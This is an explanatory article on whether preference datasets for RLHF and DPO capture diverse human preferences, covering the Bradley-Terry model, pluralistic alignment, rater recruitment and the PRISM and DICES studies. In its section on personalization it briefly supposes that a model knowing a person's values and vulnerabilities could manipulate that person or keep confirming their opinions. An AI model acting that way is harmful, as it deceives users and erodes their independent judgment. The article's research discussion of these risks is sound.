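# Whether Preference Datasets Capture the Diversity of Human Preferences for AI Alignment

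## What preference data is and how it steers a language model

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Developers use these datasets to train and evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model learns from human judgments to predict how good an answer is, and the language model then learns to write answers that the first model scores highly. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022. By 2026 RLHF had become one of several training stages, and developers now rely heavily on programs that check whether answers in mathematics and code are correct, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Preference data matters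 most where no such check exists, especially for the tone, format and manner of an answer.

After its first stage of training, on web text, a language model only continues the text it receives. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. The model produces George W. Bush's name and then runs on into state governors, gambling law and stray search terms. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the second reads like a reply. Nobody can write down a formula for what makes a reply good. Training on preference data relies instead on the fact that people can usually say which of two replies is better, and find this much easier than writing a good one themselves.

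### One prompt, two answers

One example prompt that Lambert uses is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Answer A warmly calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing the one or two most important points, and then encourages the user to rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The advice is nearly the same and neither answer is wrong, but the tone differs, and reasonable people will disagree about which answer they would rather receive.

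In a pairwise comparison, a rater (a person who compares or scores answers) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some teams also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale with no tie option in their early work on Claude. Like others, though, they reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training. The training data is therefore the same whether a rater slightly prefers the warm answer or finds the blunt one insulting.

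With a numerical rating, the rater scores each answer separately. On the 1-to-5 scale that Lambert gives as an example, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A rating dataset is a collection of such scores, and it can include several scales, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Unlike comparisons, ratings show how much a rater likes each answer. A rater who gives answers A and B scores of 5 and 4 is happy with both, and one who gives them 2 and 1 is happy with neither, but both raters would pick A in a comparison. However, raters may use the scale differently, so two people who find an answer equally good may give it different scores.

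Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one, as the widely used dataset UltraFeedback did. They cannot recover ratings from comparisons, because "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. Even when both answers are false, one still goes into the dataset as the preferred answer.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Leading developers now run many more rounds, with other kinds of training in between, but the logic of the preference stage is the same.

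1. The team first taught the model to answer at all. Hired raters wrote model answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, learned to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Next came the comparisons. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked between four and nine candidate answers, the answers shown to them to choose between. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model: a language model whose last layer they had replaced, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. Training nudges that number up for preferred answers and down for rejected ones.
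3. In the last step the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty held it close to its starting point, because a reward model is only accurate for answers that resemble the ones it learned from.

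No person reads the answers in the third step, so any rater preferences the reward model failed to learn cannot affect the result. The model learned much of what raters preferred, but not all of it. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen raters 69.6% of the time.

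The effect on the language model was large. Raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from a heap of choices to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score s, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

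P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap)], where gap = s(A) − s(B)

Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers to the panicking speaker, and 60 prefer the warm answer A. Fitting the model means finding the gap under which these choices were most probable. If p is the probability of choosing A, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is largest at p = 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives

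gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90 to 10 split a gap of about 2.2. In practice a prompt rarely gets 100 votes. A reward model is trained on a few judgments for each of many thousands of prompts and has to generalise from them, so its gap for this prompt still reflects how lopsided the votes were, but also depends on what raters chose for similar prompts.

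It does not reflect why they were lopsided. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), traces the formula back to economists' and psychologists' models of choice. In the usual derivation, a person attaches a fixed value to each option, random noise shifts each value at the moment of choosing, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this interpretation, the 60% describes one person whose choice varies from moment to moment.

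In one hypothetical population, 100 undecided people would each pick the warm answer six times out of ten if asked repeatedly. In another, 60 people always want warmth and 40 always want bluntness. One vote from each person produces, on average, a 60 to 40 split and a fitted gap of 0.41 in both populations. Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't distinguish the populations either, because two people picked at random make the same choice 52% of the time in both (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The difference shows only when the same person answers twice, since undecided people repeat their own choice 52% of the time and decided people always do.

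The two cases have very different effects on users of the finished model. A model that always answers warmly does little harm to undecided users, but in the divided population it every time gives 40 out of every 100 people the answer they did not want.

### Skipping the reward model

RLHF is expensive, since it needs at least two large models and has to generate fresh text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the third step of RLHF. If that step worked perfectly, the trained model would write an answer y with probability

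new(y) = old(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Here old(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

If the model in the 60 to 40 example starts out equally likely to write A or B, then with β = 1 it ends up writing the warm answer 60% of the time, in line with the votes. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the model writes the warm answer about 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the model, depending on β, a setting that has nothing to do with the raters.

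DPO turns the equation around and expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

s(y) = β × ln[new(y)/old(y)] + β × ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z cancels because both answers share it. The remaining difference can be computed from the language model's own probabilities. It measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since the start of training, compared with the rejected one. Training then amounts to raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, with bigger corrections for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

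In their experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO can go astray on answers that its training pairs do not cover, because it learns only from those pairs and never from the model's own new attempts. They cite a test on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Their criticism concerns how well each method generalises. Both methods handle disagreement between people in the same way, because both fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the same votes.

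### Three uses as ground truth

Developers use preference data for two purposes besides training, and in all three cases they treat the human choice as the correct answer.

The second use of preference data is ranking models. Raters compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Ouyang and colleagues used their raters' preferences as the main measure of whether InstructGPT had improved. The public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects similar comparisons on a large scale by asking visitors to vote on answers from two anonymous models.

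The third job is checking LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person. They are far cheaper than human raters, and developers now use them widely to grade models and produce training data. The usual test of a judge is how often its verdicts match human ones. According to Lambert, this check still requires people, even though machines do much of the scoring.

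Because all three jobs use the same kind of data, a gap in that data is hard to notice. Suppose the raters for all three prefer warm answers. The model learns to give warm answers, wins comparisons with them, and gets high marks from a judge that was approved because it agreed with the raters. The developer would not see from any of these results that some people wanted blunt answers.

To put a number on how far raters, or a rater and a judge, see things alike, researchers often use kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

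kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 70. If each rater picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each rater instead picks the longer answer in 80 of the 100 pairs, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06.

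Raw percentages tend to overstate agreement between raters because some of it occurs by chance. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and called this quite high. If chance agreement was 50%, that rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. OpenAI had screened and trained these raters and given them detailed instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 raters and acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those raters and the researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that many datasets still rely on a very small pool of raters and assume the Bradley-Terry model. Models built on such data now answer more than a billion people, who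 differ in whether they want warm or blunt answers, which raises the question of whether one such dataset can represent them all.

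## Deciding whose preferences the data should represent, and in what sense

Whether a dataset represents people's preferences depends on which people the developer wants to represent and on what the model should do when those people disagree. Comparisons from 1,000 Canadian adults might work well for a model that predicts Canadian opinion polls, but badly for one that has to explain the serious positions in a dispute over Indian farm law.

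Pluralistic alignment treats disagreement between people as part of the target instead of as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) splits it into three goals that researchers still use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

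### Three goals for one question

Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people support. A model with this goal would set out all three positions on the streets. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The model has to include every such answer, whether half the population holds it or a fifth.

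Two fractions show how well a model does:

coverage = supported views the model mentions / all supported views

validity = supported views the model mentions / all views the model mentions

A model that lists the three positions plus two that nobody holds gets a coverage of 1 and a validity of 3/5. Without the validity score, a model could look more pluralistic by making up opinions.

The hard part is deciding which views count as reasonable. If the range is too wide, the answer presents a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each view has. Ordinary comparisons don't help much, because they record only whether raters preferred an overview to a confident recommendation, and people's taste for assertive answers may bias them against the overview. A dataset for this goal needs raters to judge which views are defensible. In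 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives, so the behaviour seems feasible. There is less evidence about whose perspectives belong in the answer. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found no eligible study that tested coverage separately for countries or subgroups.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a specified perspective. For example, a user might ask for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, and the model has to reason from that priority. The perspective can also be that of a culture, a school of thought or a demographic group.

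It is easy to mistake a changed answer for a faithful one. If a model has to answer as an older resident would, it may produce a stereotype of older residents. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with real members of the group, before and after the instruction:

improvement = distance(model without instruction, group) − distance(model with instruction, group)

If the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, steering has helped. If it rises to 0.5, the model has reacted strongly to the instruction but become less accurate. The test should include questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether the model stereotypes them by producing differences that don't exist.

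Distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is. As a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for population g, and the right side is the share of people in g who give that answer. Over many repetitions of the question about streets, the model should favour broad expansion half the time, exemptions 30% of the time and current access 20% of the time. A standard measure of the error is total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match:

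TV = ½ × sum over all answers of |P_M − P_H|

The distance can be small even when the model makes a serious omission. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent across three answers while the model splits 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

Matching the proportions of opinions in a population is useful for trying out a survey or simulating that population. It works less well for giving advice, because someone who asks once gets one position chosen at random. Harmful opinions also appear as often as people hold them, unless the developer filters them out.

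Training on preferences may push models away from this goal. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training, using questions from international surveys. In every comparison on these questions, the trained model's answers were further from the distribution of human answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. These are old and mostly small models, but the result is consistent with the math of DPO, which can turn a 60 to 40 split among raters into a 98 to 2 split in the model's answers.

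The goals can conflict. An overview always includes the least popular position on the streets, while matching proportions produces it in one answer in five. Nobody can check a developer's claim that a dataset is "diverse" unless the developer names the goal.

### Everyone, a country or a subgroup

The reference population is the group of people whose preferences a dataset or model is meant to represent. For the car-free streets, it might be the city's residents, though commuters and shopkeepers have a stake too. The reference population for a general-purpose chatbot has no natural boundary. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population for ChatGPT would be but do not answer the question.

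Wu and Bodhwani distinguish an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup with shared social or demographic attributes. An aggregate population need not be all of humanity; a sample of adults in one country also counts if the researchers make no comparison by place or group. A national average and an estimate for people over 65 are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

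The choice can decide whether a model looks perfect or badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size choosing between options A and B, and a model that gets the groups the wrong way round:

| Share choosing A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |

For the whole population, the total variation distance is 0. For group 1 it is ½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, and for group 2 it is also 0.6. The two groups' errors cancel in the total. This hypothetical example shows only that such errors can occur, but more data on the total would not reveal them. To detect them, researchers have to know which group each answer came from.

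Finer groups need more data. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Dividing the same people by two genders, five age bands and five religions produces 50 groups, with an average of 20 people in each. The margin in a group of 20 is about 22 points, so a group that is evenly split could easily appear to favour one option by 65 to 35. Restoring the original precision in every group would take around 50,000 respondents. Statistical methods can stabilise estimates for small groups by using information from larger ones, but this requires assuming that the groups are somewhat alike.

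Developers also can't resolve whose preferences to represent by giving every group equal weight, because splitting one group into two would then double its influence even if nobody's preferences changed. Weighting groups by their share of the population avoids this problem but leaves small minorities with little influence on the combined result.

Predicting what one particular person wants is a separate task. Ziems and colleagues count personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, which seems better for judging data, because a model could reproduce national opinion exactly and still give the wrong answer to the person asking, or suit each of its current users and miss most of the views in the country. Measuring a population's preferences requires many people who resemble that population, though one answer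 from each may be enough, while predicting an individual's preferences requires many answers from that person, preferably over time. Grouping people by nationality or another attribute reduces the amount of data needed, but it treats the members of each group as more alike than they may be.

### Are preferences the right target?

So far the assumption has been that preferences are the right thing to represent. The classic argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough for a number, called utility, to express how much they want each outcome. Suppose that the AI system's preferences are equally consistent, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

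U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

He argued separately for equal weights, because someone who did not know which of these people they would be would have no reason to favour any of them. This approach is appealing because no expert's idea of a good life outranks anyone else's.

Harsanyi's theorem gives only limited support to preference datasets. Summing people's utilities requires knowing how much each person gains or loses, on a scale that allows comparison between people, but pairwise choices record only which option each person prefers. RLHF combines these choices in a way that is closer to a voting rule than to Harsanyi's sum.

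A deeper objection, made in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and a choice between two options leaves the reasons out. Two raters might both pick the blunt answer for the panicking speaker, one because time is short and the other because warmth from a machine feels insincere. Their records would be identical, but they might disagree about how to answer someone who is grieving and in no hurry. A model that has learned only their choices has no good basis for predicting that disagreement. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a related result from tests of decision-making in organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though their decision processes matched the intended ones to very different degrees.

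Some choices also have no ranking to record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. A reward model assigns each option a single number, so it always implies a ranking or a tie.

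What the data represents also depends on the question raters answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters judged how well an answer followed the user's instructions, which is one kind of quality, rather than saying what they wanted for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Their answers would be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether they think, all things considered, that such a model should exist.

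Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for a person. People adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including under oppressive conditions, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference models can treat addiction as authentic preference. Even healthy preferences change after they are recorded in a dataset, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a "static snapshot". According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging even within pluralist frameworks. The claim of uniformity is unfair to methods that model groups separately, but recording disagreement once doesn't track how it changes.

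The confusion over what raters judged is the most serious of these objections for representativeness, because it affects how every disagreement in the data should be interpreted. Two InstructGPT raters who chose differently may have had different tastes, or may have read OpenAI's instructions differently, and only a difference in taste is evidence of diversity in what people want. Developers can partly address the other objections by collecting new data as preferences change and by asking raters for their reasons.

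Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept comparisons as evidence about values, and they think a single score can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people readily trade comfort against time. But they deny that the goal is to satisfy the recorded preferences.

### Letting written standards decide

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role that the people affected would negotiate. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and considers other people's interests.

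Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a prominent example of a written standard, although the company wrote it without negotiating it with the public. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" in *Claude's Constitution*. They ask Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing and accept only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. A ranking can therefore enter training even if no person has compared the responses.

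Users' preferences still matter within limits. The panicking speaker can get blunt advice by asking for it, since users can normally turn on harsh feedback. But no user can remove the hard constraints, such as the ban on serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

People can read a written standard and object to it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model. Its weakness is that someone has to decide who writes it. Anthropic consulted outside experts, which falls well short of the negotiation among everyone affected that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions, but they aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Finding out whether people do feel comfortable takes a representative sample of their judgments,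 so preference data is still needed to check a written standard, even though it no longer sets the target.

People may not agree on any standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that separate systems can serve separate groups wherever their use does little harm to others. Using separate systems is practical, but relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to. People can also easily agree on a word such as "helpful" and still disagree about the two answers to the panicking speaker.

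### Giving each person their own answer

If 60 people want warmth and 40 want bluntness, the obvious solution is to give each person what they want. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. People in the minority on formality, detail and directness get a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation, and describes personalization as helping minorities without making the majority worse off.

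That case is strong for tone and format but weaker when an answer affects other people or the user's own beliefs. A model that knows a person's values and vulnerabilities could manipulate that person more effectively, and one that keeps confirming a person's opinions could prevent those opinions from developing. The necessary data is also sensitive, because apparently harmless preferences can reveal a person's health, finances and political views. Pooling preferences also has risks. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

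The proposed compromise is "bounded personalization". Style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary freely. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users call for safeguards, including transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. In the car-free streets example, a model could adapt its vocabulary to the user but not its traffic figures, and leading with arguments the user already likes would require care.

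Gârbacea draws the line between effects on the user and effects on others, which works better for a single answer than for answers given to many people. A flattering political answer may do no visible harm to anyone else, but if a whole electorate receives such answers, it may lose the common ground it needs for debate. Someone also has to set the limits for everybody, which is again a problem of collective choice. And some decisions, such as a city's policy for a given street, have to be the same for everyone.

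### Does every preference deserve weight?

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight seems fair, except when a preference is for harming or demeaning someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a model trained on their majority judgment will almost certainly cause harm. A perfectly representative sample would not help, because most of the population doesn't notice them either.

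Instead of giving all raters equal weight, developers could choose raters from the people a harm most directly affects, who also tend to know more about it. They could also put all the weight on the person with the strongest objection or, in the copyright example, give copyright owners a veto. Each option protects people whose objections would be lost in an average, but each can also go wrong. For example, if the strongest objection always wins, a single rater who finds any mention of contraception offensive could keep medical information from everyone else.

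Wu and Bodhwani usefully distinguish learning what people believe from deciding what a system should do about it. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, puts more weight on the first task, arguing that evaluations should capture distributions of values rather than deliver single verdicts. But a finished model still has to give some answer, so describing people's preferences cannot by itself settle how the model should behave.

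The distinction does settle the narrower question of what belongs in the dataset. A developer can keep a hostile or ill-informed judgment in the data but give it no weight in training, so that other researchers can see it and question the decision. If the developer deletes it before release, outsiders can't tell whether it was excluded on principle or because it came from an inconvenient minority.

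## Recruiting the people who rate

Developers can only weigh judgments they have collected, so the choice of raters comes before any decision about whose preferences count. Most teams choose among a small pool of trained contractors, a crowd platform, a quota sample and a nationally representative sample.

### From contractors to national samples

OpenAI hired its 40 or so InstructGPT raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A small pool is easy to train and supervise. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a rating dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, for which about 200 US contractors passed an English assessment, took a training course and rated 35 sample answers as a test. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 contractors. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by a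 version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified its guidelines, kept only the three ratings of each answer that were closest together, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Clearer guidelines prevent misunderstandings, but the other two steps can also exclude people with unusual tastes, because a rater who alone prefers blunt answers looks much like a careless one.

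Crowd platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let qualified workers choose small paid tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues built most of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset this way (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for lighter checking. But workers also decided how much to do, and when the team reviewed its data, about 20 people had produced about 80% of it. If that share held for all 169,352 comparisons, they averaged around 6,800 each. The team kept working with the prolific workers whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well.

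Quotas fix how many people from each demographic group take part. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited 3,603 people in five countries for Meta's Community Alignment dataset and marked out a subset of 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They reserve the word "representative" for a separate survey, for which the polling company YouGov also matched participants to each country's population on education and region.

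| Dataset | Raters | Recruitment | Judgments per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Usually given as 115, in fact more | US crowd workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk | Unknown | 1 |
| HelpSteer | About 200 | Trained US contractors | About 186 rated answers (mean) | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | US contractors | About 64 rated answers (mean, after filtering) | At least 3 |
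| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Research platform, with quotas and census matching | 19 comparisons (median) | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Labelling platform, with a balanced subset | 67 comparisons (median) | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The means for the two HelpSteer datasets are the number of published ratings divided by the number of raters. The figure of 115 for HH-RLHF is a misreading that others have repeated. In Bai and colleagues' paper, 115 is the number of general workers who answered a demographic survey, which 28 people from the selected group also answered. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 324 workers for the part of the project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

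The number of judgments per rater matters for personalization, and the number of raters per item matters for measuring disagreement. HH-RLHF is of little use for either because the published data doesn't show which rater made each choice.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

To learn how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for research participants. In the UK and the US, they obtained samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered no such samples elsewhere, so they opened 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. They paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which comes to roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 people, so recruiting a broad pool need not be expensive.

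Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and about how a model should behave. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations, usually six each: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models, instructed to use no more than 50 words, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, and the participant rated two of its answers at each later turn.

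In the first of three case studies using these conversations, the researchers sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics to see what people talk about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. Of the links they tested between background and topic, 11% passed a significance threshold that about 1% would pass by chance. Still, people from different backgrounds mostly talked about the same topics. In 84% of small clusters of similar messages, the participants were at least as mixed as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still differed in the answers they preferred.

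Kirk and colleagues ranked all 21 models by their wins in pairwise comparisons, then repeated the ranking for parts of the sample. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 2 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and poorly in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of the regional differences may be noise, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. All these models are now obsolete, but small samples can make any ranking unreliable.

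### When another group chooses the model

The third case study most closely resembles a developer with the wrong raters. Kirk and colleagues chose one model for everybody by taking the one a small group rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited other people. They call this welfare, and measure it by the average rating people gave the chosen model and by how often people rated it highest among the models they saw. The small group was either a random draw of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated the draws many times, separately for the UK and the US.

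Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. Groups drawn from a single part of the population tended to reduce welfare for people outside it. In the US, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people from the full sample, whose choices were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

The result for white raters is stranger. In the US, 100 white people chose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative people did, yet their choices left non-white people worse off. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 75% of a population belong to a majority group, and the two groups rate two models as follows:

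| Average rating | Majority (75%) | Minority (25%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72 | 60 | 69 |
| Model Y | 66 | 70 | 67 |

Majority raters see a gap of six points and almost always choose X. A mixed group of raters sees a gap of only two points, so in a small sample it sometimes chooses Y by chance. When it does, the population's average rating falls by two points while the minority's rises by ten. A developer who looks only at the average would conclude that the majority-only sample was better.

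No choice of raters satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The UK and the US have about 5% of the world's people but supply at least 300 participants each, together two fifths of the total. Even the census-matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers only partly corrected the difference.

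Letting participants choose their own topics also has a drawback, because each conversation has only one rater. If a Kenyan participant gives one answer 40 points and a Canadian gives another answer 80, the difference may come from their tastes, their questions, the models or how they use the slider. Researchers can look for similar questions, such as those about the existence of God, but they cannot calculate how much raters agree on the same answers. Community Alignment avoids this problem for its 2,582 shared prompts, and its raters also wrote their own prompts.

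### How much background explains

If people's backgrounds largely determined their judgments, demographic quotas would capture most of the diversity in a population. To test this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke bad answers. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups (three age bands in each of four ethnic groups) and removed 19 raters for poor work. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the US and India.

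*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this data in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters, so raters disagreed within each group as well as between them. Under a majority vote of three, the conversation would be labeled unsafe about 30% of the time with three white raters and 78% of the time with three Black raters. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and a few gaps of this size would arise by chance among 350 conversations, but the history of racist violence in the US makes it likely that this gap reflects a real difference.

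Homan and colleagues found that combinations of raters' attributes mattered across all 1,340 conversations, especially the combination of ethnicity and gender for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters reacted particularly strongly to more harmful conversations. Only ten of the 252 raters were Indigenous, so that finding may not extend to other Indigenous people.

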